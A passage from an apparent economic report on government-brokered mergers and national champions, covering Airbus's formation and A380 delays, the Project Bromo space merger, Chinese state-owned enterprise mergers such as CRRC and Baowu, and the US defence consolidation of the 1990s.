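| Nuclear reactors | EDF | Built most of France's power stations, and exported |
| High-speed trains | SNCF | Alstom became a leading exporter |
| Telephone exchanges | State telephone administration | CGE's Alcatel became one of the world's largest makers |
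| Defence electronics | The armed forces | Thomson's business became Thales |
| Computers | Private businesses | CII lost its independence, and its successor Bull needed repeated state aid |
| Steel | Private manufacturers | Rescued in 1978, then shrank for a decade |
| Televisions | Households | Thomson's business lost heavily and had to restructure |

Thomson offers the closest comparison, because one group owned both a defence business and a television business. In 1996 the government tried to sell the television business to South Korea's Daewoo for a symbolic one franc, after paying down its debts, but the privatisation commission refused. The defence business was valuable enough for two French groups to compete for it. The two businesses differed in more than their customers, because televisions faced harsher Asian competition than radar did.

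A state customer did not guarantee success. Cohen counts the state's later plans for cable television, satellites and the Minitel, a home terminal connected to the telephone network, as white elephants. He still thinks the policy of building champions worked on the whole, and notes that 38 of the world's 500 largest companies were French. He admits that nobody knows how French industry would have done without the policy. A review of one of his later books in La Vie des idées (2023) says that he openly takes sides but reflects forty years of French debate particularly well.

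Export sales are also a lenient test of a national champion, because they don't measure what it charged at home. If EDF or the telephone administration paid a champion more than a foreign supplier would have charged, French households helped support that champion through their bills, and its accounts would not show this.

### The Airbus consortium

An airliner falls between these two groups of products. Governments can influence what a national airline buys, but no European country had enough airlines to pay for developing a large aircraft. In 1967 the French, West German and British governments agreed to develop one together. Britain withdrew in April 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. The following month, France and West Germany signed an agreement to continue.

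Airbus Industrie was formed in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a joint activity without merging. Aérospatiale and its German partner, Deutsche Airbus, each held half. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 with 4.2 per cent. Each partner was liable for all the consortium's debts, which reassured airlines that someone would remain to supply spare parts.

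The consortium sold the aircraft, but the partners designed and built them in their own factories. France made the cockpit and part of the central fuselage, Germany most of the rest of the fuselage, and Spain the horizontal tail. Hawker Siddeley, one of the two airframe groups that ministers had assembled in 1960, continued to make the wings as a subcontractor after the British government withdrew. Large transport aircraft carried the sections to Toulouse for assembly. A partner's share of the work roughly matched its share of the consortium, so each government could see that its money supported jobs at home.

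This arrangement gave the partners a reason to overcharge. Suppose a partner with a 37.9 per cent share persuaded the others to pay it €1 million more for a fuselage. The consortium would earn €1 million less, and the partner would bear €379,000 of that, so it would gain €621,000 overall. A partner with a 20 per cent share would gain €800,000 from the same increase. The partners negotiated these prices without showing each other their full costs, which made it hard for anyone to know what an Airbus cost to build.

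Governments paid for much of the development through launch aid. Suppose governments lend €3 billion for a new airliner and collect €10 million on each of the first 400 sold. If it sells 400, they receive €4 billion. If it sells only 250, they receive €2.5 billion and the maker owes nothing more. A bank would want a high return for accepting that risk.

The first model, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold so badly that finished aircraft stood at Toulouse without buyers, but the governments kept paying. In 1978 the American carrier Eastern Air Lines ordered 23, after Airbus let it try four almost free of charge. Britain, which had also considered making wings for Boeing, returned in January 1979, when the newly nationalised British Aerospace took 20 per cent and the French and German shares fell to 37.9 per cent each.

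### From four partners to one company

By the 1990s the partners wanted a single company that could control costs and buy parts centrally. In 1997 they agreed to form one by 1999, but the British and Germans did not want to merge with Aérospatiale while the French state owned it. British Aerospace and Germany's DASA came close to merging in 1998, but British Aerospace bought GEC's defence business instead and became BAE Systems. The French government made a deal with DASA possible by reducing its control of Aérospatiale, merging it with the private group Matra in 1999 and selling shares to the public.

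In July 2000 Aérospatiale-Matra, DASA and CASA combined to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). The following year EADS and BAE transferred their Airbus factories to a new company, of which EADS owned 80 per cent and BAE 20 per cent. They expected this to save about €350 million a year. BAE sold its share to EADS in 2006 for €2.75 billion.

EADS was still balanced between France and Germany, with two chairmen and two chief executives, one from each country in each post. This compromise made the merger acceptable to both governments, but it also let managers in Hamburg and Toulouse appeal to a superior from their own country.

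### The A380's wiring

Production of the A380, a double-deck airliner for more than 500 passengers, showed how incomplete the integration was. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of wiring. Designers in Hamburg used an older version of the Catia design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and the two versions did not exchange data properly. When rear fuselage sections arrived from Hamburg with their wiring installed, many cables were too short to connect. Airbus sent German electricians to Toulouse to rewire the first aircraft by hand.

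In June 2006 Airbus announced a delay of six to seven months to A380 deliveries, and EADS shares fell by 26 per cent in a day. In October it announced a further delay of about a year. It then planned to deliver 84 aircraft by the end of 2010 but delivered 41. EADS estimated that the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion up to 2010. This was nearly 14 times the annual savings the partners had expected from forming a single company, or about €19 million for each of the 251 A380s Airbus built.

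EADS went from two chief executives to one in 2007, and Airbus began a programme to cut 10,000 jobs and bring its national operations under common management. Hawker Siddeley and British Leyland had also been slow to integrate, but nobody could calculate what the delay cost.

National rivalry does not explain all of the €4.8 billion cost. Boeing had no governments to balance, yet its 787 reached its first customer in 2011, more than three years late, partly because Boeing had given so much of the work to outside suppliers. The A380 sold poorly because airlines increasingly preferred smaller aircraft with two engines, not because of the wiring, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021.

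### Subsidy or merger?

Airbus overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003, and again in 2019.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 294 | 620 |
| 2003 | 305 | 281 |
| 2012 | 588 | 601 |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 |
| 2025 | 793 | 600 |

Airbus had been a single company for only two years in 2003, and most of the aircraft it delivered that year were A320s and A330s, which the consortium had launched in the 1980s. Full merger therefore can't explain how Airbus caught up. It may have helped later, but much of Airbus's lead since 2019 comes from Boeing's troubles, beginning with the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

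The United States has long argued that Airbus succeeded because of subsidies, and it took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body found that European governments had lent to Airbus on easier terms than a commercial lender would have offered, and that Boeing had lost sales as a result. It accepted that Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same times without the help. A year later it found that Boeing had also received subsidies that harmed Airbus, including research money from NASA and tax breaks from Washington state.

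Arbitrators allowed the United States to impose trade penalties on about $7.5 billion of European exports a year in 2019, and the EU to do the same to about $4 billion of American exports in 2020. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years. The rulings are good evidence that launch aid mattered, but the difference between the two awards is a poor measure of which side received more government support, because the arbitrators were estimating harm to the other side's sales.

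Governments had been subsidising European airliners for years without creating a rival to Boeing. Britain gave launch aid to the VC10. France paid more than half the cost of developing Dassault's Mercure, which flew in 1971 and found only one customer, the French domestic airline Air Inter. West Germany supported the VFW 614, a small jet, but its makers built only 19. These aircraft were smaller than the A300, and the Mercure's range was too short for many airlines, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that money alone was not enough. Working together gave the Airbus partners several home airlines to sell to and enough public money for a whole family of aircraft. It also meant that governments that might each have supported a rival design paid for the same one.

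Nobody tried a European consortium without subsidies, so it is unknown how much the consortium contributed apart from them. Under strategic trade theory, part of the profit that Airbus took from Boeing counts as a gain to Europe, but a full account would also deduct the subsidies and add what airlines saved because Boeing had a stronger competitor.

The economist Paul Seabright, whom Cohen quotes, thinks champions suit industries with large firms, advanced technology, little product variety and a need for long commitment, and are therefore a better idea in aircraft than in computers. He doubts that governments are worse than markets at picking winners, but says "markets are much better at terminating projects" that fail. The governments' patience saved the A300 in the 1970s, when a private lender might well have stopped funding it. The British and French governments showed the same patience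 with Concorde, of which only 14 entered airline service.

### Two mergers that governments stopped

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems disclosed talks on a merger that would give EADS shareholders 60 per cent of the new group and BAE shareholders 40 per cent. EADS earned most of its money from airliners and wanted more defence work, especially in the United States, where BAE was a major supplier. This time the companies wanted the merger, but the governments could not agree. Britain wanted to limit the French and German states' influence, partly to protect BAE's access to secret American contracts. France wanted to keep a stake, and Germany wanted parity with France and guarantees for its own factories. BAE's largest shareholder also objected. The companies ended the talks on 10 October, the deadline under British takeover rules.

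Two months later the French, German and Spanish governments agreed to loosen their control of EADS, with smaller shareholdings and no direct say in its strategy. The company renamed itself Airbus Group in 2014. Cohen argued in 2007 that successful champions come to see the state as an obstacle to international alliances, and the failed merger fits that argument well.

Siemens and Alstom agreed in 2017 to combine their train businesses in a company headquartered in France, with Siemens owning half the shares, according to DW. The French and German governments strongly favoured the deal, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, but the European Commission vetoed it on 6 February 2019. The Commission said in its press release, reprinted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Mergers*, that the merger would have raised prices for railway signalling and the next generation of very high-speed trains.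 It considered competition from China's CRRC too uncertain to count.

Siemens (2019) insisted that the companies' proposed remedies (sales of businesses or other concessions to protect competition) dealt with all the Commission's concerns, and that established European firms had shown strong interest. The Commission found the remedies inadequate. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, promised joint proposals with Germany to reform the merger rules.

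Vetoes of this kind are rare. Over the previous ten years the Commission had approved more than 3,000 mergers and blocked seven (Vestager, 2019, *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens*). It blocked another merger, in copper, on the same day. The veto did not stop Alstom from growing. In 2021 it bought the train business of Canada's Bombardier, after agreeing to sell some factories and products. It then had trouble with contracts it had inherited, and ran so short of cash that it asked shareholders for €1 billion in 2024. Siemens's train business stayed profitable on its own, so Siemens at least did not need the merger to survive, though neither result shows how a combined company would have done.

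### The European space merger in 2026

The next test is Project Bromo, a plan by Airbus, Italy's Leonardo and France's Thales to combine their satellite and space-service businesses. The three companies agreed to it on 23 October 2025, and Airbus (2025) said the new company could start work in 2027 if regulators approved. *EU-Kommission will "Project Bromo" durchwinken* (2026) reports that Airbus would own 35 per cent and Leonardo and Thales 32.5 per cent each, and puts the combined annual revenue at about €6.5 billion.

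The main motive for the merger is competition from SpaceX, which builds and launches satellites and runs the Starlink internet network. *Europe's new space merger explores the FOMO frontier* (Hepher, Rosemain and Pollina, 2025) describes three old rivals that SpaceX had brought close to failure. According to Fidelity's *European satellite firms in preliminary EU talks over merger plan*, the Commission had opposed earlier attempts to create a single European satellite maker. Airbus's chief executive hoped it would now be more lenient.

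Bromo looks more like a permitted merger than a brokered one, because the companies had commercial reasons to pursue it. But the distinction is not clear-cut, since the French state owns shares in Airbus and Thales and the Italian state is Leonardo's largest shareholder. In June 2026 President Macron said that he and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had reaffirmed their support, and that creating leading companies sometimes required bringing large European firms together (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Spazio*).

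In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went further, telling a space summit in Paris that European companies now competed mainly at world level and that this was the point of the three companies' plan. The companies had not yet formally notified the Commission of the merger (Euractiv, *Fusion des géants européens du spatial*). *Von der Leyen's blessing for EU satellite 'champion' raises due process concerns* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026) called her comments at best a misstep and at worst grounds for a complaint. That could matter in court, because the German satellite maker OHB had already said it would consider legal action if the Commission approved the merger (Lo Nostro, 2026, *Germany's OHB to consider legal action*).

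By December 2026 the companies were still working towards approval. In June, Leonardo's chief executive, Lorenzo Mariani, expected it by the second half of 2027, according to Teleborsa's *Mariani (Leonardo), atteso entro il 2027 l'ok europeo al progetto spaziale Bromo* (2026). *EU-Kommission will "Project Bromo" durchwinken* cites an October Bloomberg report suggesting that the Commission would clear the merger quickly once the companies notified it. But on 17 November Mariani said that they were still finalising an offer of remedies and did not want to give up so much that the champion was no longer worth creating (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Leonardo*). The companies also need approval elsewhere, including in Morocco, where the competition authority, the Conseil de la concurrence (2026), invited comments on the merger until 9 September.

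Mariani said that talks on how to run the new company were moving quickly. With three owners and no majority, the company could have the same trouble as the Airbus consortium if each owner protects its own factories. French staff representatives have finished their formal consultation, and the CFDT union supported the merger after winning guarantees for employees, according to Syndicalisme Hebdo's *Projet Bromo : la CFDT obtient des garanties sociales*. De Robertis (2026) reports in *Per far decollare Bromo serve un'Europa che giochi ad armi pari* that the French government also supports the merger, but intends to watch its effects on jobs and on national military technology. If Italy and Germany ask for the same protection, the company may struggle to close a duplicate satellite factory anywhere.

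## Mergers of Chinese state-owned enterprises

In China, the central government often owns both of the firms it wants to merge, so it can order the merger as their shareholder. It has carried out dozens of these compelled mergers since 2003. The companies behind Project Bromo, by contrast, have to agree with one another and then satisfy several governments.

### SASAC and its companies

The State Council, China's cabinet, created the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) in 2003 to hold the central government's stakes in large non-financial firms. Provinces and cities have their own SASACs, which own local firms.

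The number of central enterprises, the firms under the national SASAC, fell from 196 in 2003 to 97 in 2019, while their total assets rose from 8 trillion to 87 trillion yuan. The average central enterprise therefore became about 22 times larger, partly through growth and partly through mergers. The number has since risen to 101, according to Yicai (2026), because the government has also been founding new groups.

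In the 1990s and 2000s, the government tried to make state firms compete with each other. But according to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, the later mergers were meant to cut excess capacity, reduce competition between state firms at home and create companies large enough to compete abroad. The government also expected economies of scale to lower prices.

Some evidence suggests that having one accountable owner helps. *Unification of power and responsibilities for state‐owned enterprises* compares state firms that came under the new local SASACs with state firms that did not. The first group became more productive and tied managers' pay more closely to results. But gaining a supervisor did not necessarily involve a merger.

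### How an owner orders a merger

The State Council must approve a merger of central enterprises. One state body then usually gives the shares to another in a "transfer without payment".

The Communist Party controls the top appointments. Its Organisation Department chooses the heads of about fifty of the most important groups, and SASAC chooses most of the others. A chairman who opposed a merger would therefore be opposing the people who decide his next job. Even so, the state is not a unified owner. Brandt, Dai and Zhang (2024) describe the structure of these groups as a product of several interests, including those of the Party, SASAC, senior managers and minority investors.

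Minority investors matter because central enterprises keep many of their businesses in listed companies, and the government can't give away shares it doesn't own. Usually one listed company issues new shares to the other's shareholders in exchange for their old ones. Those shareholders vote on the swap, and this vote is the main chance private owners have to refuse.

The newest central enterprise, the China Special Chemical Group, received the right to manage businesses before owning them. SASAC announced the group on 2 December 2026. According to China National Radio (2026), a state arms maker first gave it the right to manage the arms maker's 21.74 per cent stake in Jiangnan Chemical, a listed explosives company, and all of a chemical research group. Ownership will follow, without payment. Zhou Lisha, a researcher at Tsinghua University, explained that the explosives business needs a merger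 review and that military work needs new permits. If the shares moved first and one approval came late, it would be unclear who owned the business.

A single owner can also order a merger that lowers the firms' combined value, which independent owners would refuse unless the government made up the loss. Single ownership removes the need for persuasion, but also a useful check, because no one bargains over what each firm is worth.

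### CSR and CNR become CRRC

China once had a single state train maker. *Railroaded?* (Viard, 2014) reports that, to introduce competition, the government spun off the company's assets to form CNR in 2000 and CSR in 2002. According to PYMNTS, the two were supposed to serve different regions, but both expanded beyond them.

They also began to undercut each other abroad. CSR won about 6 billion yuan of orders in Argentina within half a year, and CNR accused it of winning them with low prices, according to the trade article *China CNR Accused Domestic Archrival CSR of Low-Price Competition in Argentina*.

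In a tender like this, a merger can benefit the home country even if it doesn't cut costs. Suppose CSR can build a carriage for $1.2 million, CNR for $1.3 million and the cheapest foreign maker for $2 million. If all three bid, CSR has to bid just under $1.3 million to win. A merged company could charge almost $2 million, and the foreign buyer would pay the difference. If a foreign maker could also build the carriage for $1.3 million, China would gain nothing from the merger. In either case, China's own railway loses a choice of supplier.

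Officials presented the merger of CSR and CNR as a way to win more business abroad. Wang Zhigang, of SASAC's research centre, described it to Beijing Review (2014) as an attempt to promote the Chinese high-speed train internationally. The companies announced the terms on 30 December 2014, under which CNR shareholders would receive 1.1 new CSR shares for each CNR share. China Business Review valued the combined company at $26 billion. It took the name CRRC and listed its shares in June 2015, when it had 186,963 employees, according to Belt and Road Portal's *CRRC Corporation Limited*.

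Managers at both firms reportedly opposed the merger, as did managers at the state railway, their main customer. Japanese carmakers' executives stopped MITI's plan in the 1960s, but these managers worked for the state, which wanted the merger.

Viard used share prices to test whether the merger would mainly cut costs or raise prices. Shares in CRRC's foreign competitors should have fallen if investors expected CRRC to become more efficient, and risen if they expected it to charge more. On the day of SASAC's announcement, shares in Alstom, Siemens and Bombardier rose by an average of 0.86 per cent, and their home markets by 0.72 per cent. A more careful version of the test also found no significant effect. However, all three companies had other large businesses, so any effect on their share prices may have been too small to detect.

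CRRC's later accounts also show little change. Its revenue was about 242 billion yuan in 2015 and 246 billion in 2024, and its gross margin stayed between roughly 20 and 23 per cent. Sales outside mainland China still made up about a tenth of the total. The merger may have produced some savings that were obscured by a stagnant home market, but the export growth that officials wanted was modest at best.

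CRRC's size and state ownership also made it a political target. *Merger of two Chinese rail manufacturing companies* (Bütikofer, 2016), a question from a German member of the European Parliament, described CRRC as more than twice as large as its nearest competitor. European politicians later used the same comparison to argue for merging Siemens and Alstom. In 2019 the US Congress restricted the spending of federal transit money on Chinese trains. In 2024 a CRRC subsidiary withdrew from a Bulgarian tender after the European Commission began investigating its subsidies.

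CRRC continued to develop new trains but kept separate design teams. Two versions of the Fuxing high-speed train entered service in 2017, one from a former CSR factory in Qingdao and the other from a former CNR factory in Changchun. Development had begun before the merger, which could explain why there were two. But in December 2024, nearly ten years after the merger, the same two factories presented separate prototypes of the Fuxing's successor, the CR450. CRRC may have lost some of the expected savings by paying for two designs, but it kept some of the benefits of parallel research.

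### Baowu and the steel mergers

In 2016 the government merged Baosteel, of Shanghai, with Wuhan Iron and Steel to form Baowu. This was partly a rescue, because Wuhan's listed company had lost about 7.5 billion yuan the year before. Baowu then absorbed steelmakers owned by provinces. In 2019, for example, Anhui province gave it 51 per cent of Magang's parent company.

China's government wanted the ten largest steel groups to make 60 to 70 per cent of the country's steel. In mid-2018 they had 48.8 per cent of the country's steelmaking capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Steel Giants Forge Merger as China Moves to Strengthen State Sector* (2018).

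*The Geography of Market Power* (Brandt, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of the steel mergers of 2018 to 2024. Steel is expensive to transport, so a mill competes mainly with mills close enough to supply the same customers. The paper uses regional sales to estimate how much buyers cared about price and distance, and plant records to estimate each firm's costs. It then simulates the market under different owners. A merged group could save money by negotiating lower iron ore prices and by teaching its better methods to the plants it bought.

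The best results came from mergers within a region, led by the most efficient firms. In the most favourable simulation, costs fell by 12.5 per cent and prices by 4 per cent, and the total benefit to buyers and producers rose by 24 per cent. The actual mergers achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain, and Baowu's deals accounted for about 60 per cent of the gain achieved. Prices did not fall and profit margins rose, so most of the benefit went to the steelmakers.

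The study's explanation is that officials favoured size. Private steelmakers had lower costs on average, but ownership restrictions often prevented them from buying state firms. Provincial governments also preferred mergers that kept capacity within their borders. Mergers can therefore be refused again when the central government doesn't own both firms.

These figures come from a model, and the best case assumes that a weak plant can adopt the methods of the firm that buys it. British Leyland and Nippon Steel both had trouble doing this. If methods spread slowly, even well-designed mergers would fall short of the simulated results. The comparison between designs is still informative, because the same assumption applies to mergers led by large, inefficient firms.

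### The two shipbuilding groups

Shipbuilding also went from one company to two and back to one. In 1999 the government split the state shipbuilder into CSSC, mainly in the south, and CSIC, mainly in the north. In November 2019 it put both into a new company, also called CSSC, with about 310,000 employees.

The parent companies merged quickly, but their main listed shipbuilders combined only in September 2025, almost six years later. The new group has done well in the meantime, but the worldwide boom in ship orders explains CSSC's recovery better than the merger does. South Korea's big shipbuilders also returned to profit by 2024, even though the European Commission had vetoed a planned merger between two of them in 2022.

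### Cigarettes, airlines and patents

China's tobacco regulator used a size rule to push small cigarette manufacturers to combine. *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity* (Rubens, 2023) found that farmers had to accept lower prices for their tobacco leaf because they had fewer factories to sell to. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the markdown, the gap between what leaf was worth to a factory and what the factory paid, increased by 30 per cent. Rubens also found that the policy lowered productivity in the industry as a whole, although officials had defended it as a way to raise productivity.

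The cheaper tobacco leaf would have appeared in a cigarette company's accounts as a lower cost, although the saving came at farmers' expense. Part of the saving in the steel simulations also comes at suppliers' expense, through bargaining over ore. But China imports most of its ore, so foreign mining companies would bear much of that loss.

Air fares also suggest market power. China had two airline mergers in 2010, one between airlines with overlapping networks and one between airlines whose networks mostly complemented each other. The merging airlines' prices followed similar patterns in both cases, although one would expect the first merger to affect fares more.

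The evidence on patents is more favourable to mergers. Between 2007 and 2019, listed state firms that made acquisitions went on to apply for more patents than similar firms that did not. The increase was larger when they bought private firms than when they bought other state firms, apparently because private shareholders gained a say in strategy. However, acquisitions had no significant overall effect on patents across 697 listed manufacturers that made them between 2000 and 2012. Most of these deals were much smaller than a merger of two central enterprises, and the acquiring firms' managers had often chosen them, so the usual selection problem applies.

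### Spreading support across competitors

Governments can also support an industry without merging its firms. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, asked whether Chinese subsidies worked better when many competitors received them. In their theory, two capable firms often prefer to make different products to avoid competing. If the government supports both in the same industry, each has to improve to stay ahead of the other, which doesn't happen when only one is subsidized.

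The researchers had data on China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They measured how widely support was spread as

D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one firm's share of the subsidies in its industry. If one firm gets everything, D is 0. If four firms get a quarter each, D is 0.75. They then compared each firm with itself in other years, to see whether it was more productive when D was higher.

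A rise in D from 0 to 1 was associated with about 3.9 per cent higher productivity, so moving from one recipient to four equal ones would be associated with a gain of about 2.9 per cent. The estimates were larger for tax holidays and cheap loans. Because successful firms might attract subsidies, the researchers left out each firm's own subsidy when they calculated D for that firm. The result could still reflect an industry-wide cause, since a growing industry might have both more subsidised firms and faster productivity growth.

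The study also tested whether support worked better in industries that were already competitive. The basic estimates for this are less convincing, showing almost no effect for subsidies and a negative effect for tax holidays.

For mergers, the main limitation is that the estimates exclude majority state-owned firms, the ones SASAC merges. Aghion and colleagues left them out because they behaved differently. In 2007 about 25 per cent of state firms received subsidies, compared with 12 per cent of private Chinese firms, and state firms paid interest at little more than half the private rate. Firms with soft budget constraints may respond less to competition. The results give reason to doubt backing one champion, but they don't measure what happens when two state firms merge.

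### Competition law when one owner holds both firms

China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, covers state firms but exempts mergers between companies that already have the same majority owner. If SASAC counts as such an owner, a merger of two central enterprises only rearranges one owner's property and is exempt. Otherwise, the merger removes a competitor and needs a review.

When the Chinese nuclear company CGN planned a joint venture with France's EDF in 2016, the European Commission treated CGN and SASAC's other energy companies as one business because SASAC could coordinate them. But CSR and CNR competed for train orders in Argentina even though they had the same owner, so a merger of state-owned companies can still end real competition.

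Chinese authorities blocked only three mergers between 2008 and 2021, and none was between central enterprises. The three were Coca-Cola's bid for a juice maker, an alliance of European shipping lines, and a merger of two video-game streaming sites.

Foreign authorities can also review these mergers, but only for their effects on their own markets. CSR and CNR both supplied metro trains in Singapore, and the Competition Commission of Singapore (CCS) cleared their merger in six weeks. The companies had argued that Singapore bought trains through open tenders in which many foreign makers could bid, according to CCS's *Proposed Merger between China CNR Corporation Limited and CSR Corporation Limited* (2015). China's state railway was in a much weaker position than Singapore because it bought most of its trains from the two companies.

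### The mergers of 2025 and 2026

Common ownership does not guarantee a merger. In February 2025, listed companies controlled by the state carmaker Dongfeng and by the parent of its rival Changan disclosed that their owners were planning a restructuring. The press expected the two carmakers to merge, but Dongfeng dropped out in June, and in July the government made Changan a separate central enterprise.

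In January 2026 the State Council approved the largest merger since then, between the oil refiner Sinopec and China National Aviation Fuel, which supplies the country's airports. The two companies work at different stages of the same business. In October the government founded the National Data Group to develop data for uses that include AI, according to The Beijing News (2026).

Most current mergers combine parts of companies rather than whole companies. People's Daily Online (2026) reports that central enterprises have carried out more than 1,100 integration projects since the start of 2025, covering about 6.8 trillion yuan of assets. The special chemicals group, for example, takes specialised businesses out of larger groups where they had been a low priority. Its supporters say this will end duplicated research. Some of that research may have been useful parallel work, though, and an official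 comparing two laboratories with similar names would find it hard to tell.

SASAC has become more critical of mergers based on size. In November 2026 its deputy head, Li Zhen, told state firms to abandon the habit of "big eats small" and let the more innovative company lead, according to Xinhua (2026). Li also warned against mergers that merely rescue weak firms, and asked merged companies to combine their management, staff and safety practices quickly.

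As owner, the government can quickly order the transfer of a steelworks, but that order cannot settle which furnace to close or whose methods to use. The local government may also want to keep the jobs. Ten years after Baowu's creation, 30 of its subsidiaries had drawn up a list of more than 300 integration projects for 2026 alone.

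## What statistical studies of American defence mergers and national champions find

In the 1990s the Defense Department encouraged American weapons makers to merge. The government did not own these companies, so it could not order them to merge as China's government could, but it was their largest customer and the only buyer of much of what they made. The department kept records of millions of contracts, government auditors checked the savings it claimed from the mergers, and antitrust officials stopped one of the largest deals. Researchers therefore have better evidence on these mergers than on most of the others in this report.

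### The dinner of 1993

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of 20 to 25 defence firms to dinner. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) recounts that Perry showed them a graph indicating that the shrinking budget could not support so many companies. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged them to merge. One guest, Norman Augustine of Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the "Last Supper". The defence budget fell by more than 15 per cent between 1991 and 1996, according to WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023).

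In July 1993 the department announced that it would help pay for closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers after a merger, but it did not say who should merge with whom. According to GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the payments applied to contracts whose price depended on the contractor's costs, and an official had to expect the merger to save the department money overall or preserve a critical capability. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". In 1996 Congress required the projected savings to be at least twice the payments, unless the merger preserved a critical capability.

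Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments.

A prime contractor is the firm that holds the main contract for a weapon system and manages its suppliers. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. It also counts American suppliers of particular weapons:

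| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These counts are more informative than the fall from 51 to 5, which depends on the firms included. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* starts with roughly 75 aerospace companies in 1980 and also ends with five. The five largest contractors still received less than a third of the Defense Department's contract spending in 2000.

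### Would the firms have merged anyway?

According to Brookings' *Merger Mania*, the industry's spokesmen attributed its mergers to a merger wave across the American economy and to defence cuts that had left too many factories. *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (Brady and Greenfield, 2010) tested the first explanation by looking for structural breaks, or dates when a trend changes abruptly. The breaks in defence data roughly matched those in the wider economy. Mullins concludes from this and an earlier study that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner, though the department may have sped up consolidation and helped some deals avoid antitrust challenges.

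The timing of the defence mergers is weak evidence that Perry's policy caused them, because the policy coincided with the national merger boom. The tests show that the boom could explain the timing, but they can't rule out an effect of the policy. Budgets had been falling since the mid-1980s, but the five largest contractors' share of spending stayed roughly constant for nine years and then began to rise quickly in 1994, which is consistent with either explanation.

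The restructuring payments probably did not decide whether firms merged. By the end of 1997 the Defense Department had paid about $315 million in restructuring costs for seven combinations of defence businesses, while Lockheed Martin was offering $11.6 billion for Northrop Grumman alone. The prospect of losing orders mattered more. Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) describes the department's message to firms as a choice between merging, teaming up and withering "for lack of contract nourishment". The department brokered the mergers only in a weak sense, since the firms chose their own partners and many might have merged without encouragement.

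### Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman

Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced their merger in July 1997. The Justice Department sued to stop it on 23 March 1998, with the Defense Department's support. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase of Northrop* (1998) said they were two of only three firms able to lead the development of advanced combat aircraft. They were also the only two makers of airborne early warning radar. The merged company would have received nearly 28 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research.

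Officials also worried about vertical integration, where one firm makes both a weapon and its components. Lockheed might choose its own radar for an aircraft over a rival's better one, or sell radar to a rival aircraft maker on poor terms. The government wanted the companies to sell businesses with annual sales of almost $4 billion, but they offered to sell $1 billion, according to Government Executive's *Feds Seek to Stop Lockheed Deal* (1998). The companies abandoned the merger on 16 July.

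William Cohen, then Secretary of Defense, said the problems resulted from the industry's recent consolidation, which his department had encouraged five years earlier. In 2022 the department called for closer review of further mergers.

### How Carril and Duggan tested the effects

The most careful study of these mergers is Carril and Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020). It uses records of 4.3 million new contracts and contract changes from fiscal years 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 markets such as guided missiles, ships and research.

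They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 1 if one firm makes every sale and 0.1 if ten firms have equal shares. But concentration can rise for reasons unrelated to mergers. If one firm invents a much better radar, it will win more orders, and officials may stop asking for other bids. Comparing concentrated markets with the rest would then give a misleading answer.

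Carril and Duggan therefore used only the rise in concentration that one would expect from a merger, given the firms' earlier market shares. If two firms have shares a and b, merging them raises the index by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The same merger can therefore greatly increase concentration in one market and hardly affect another. Lockheed and Martin Marietta show the difference:

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Expected rise | Actual rise a year later |
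|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If the merger changed how the government bought things, the change should be greater for missiles and research than for weapons. Comparing these markets also removes the effect of anything that affected all markets equally, such as a new contracting rule.

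### Less competition, but no clear rise in costs

The mergers made defence procurement less competitive. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of two firms that each have 10 per cent of a market raises the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by 6.8 percentage points. The average share was 42 per cent. They estimate that such a merger also raises the share spent through cost-plus contracts, which averaged 15.1 per cent, by 5.1 points. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's costs and a fee, so it takes on more of the risk of going over budget, which the contractor bears under a fixed-price contract.

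Competition did not decline in the markets where Lockheed and Northrop overlapped after their planned merger was abandoned. Because these two firms had also chosen to merge, it should have declined if the result arose only because firms merged in markets where they already expected less competition. The test isn't perfect, since the data cover only about three years after the deal collapsed, and officials had opposed it precisely because the firms overlapped so much.

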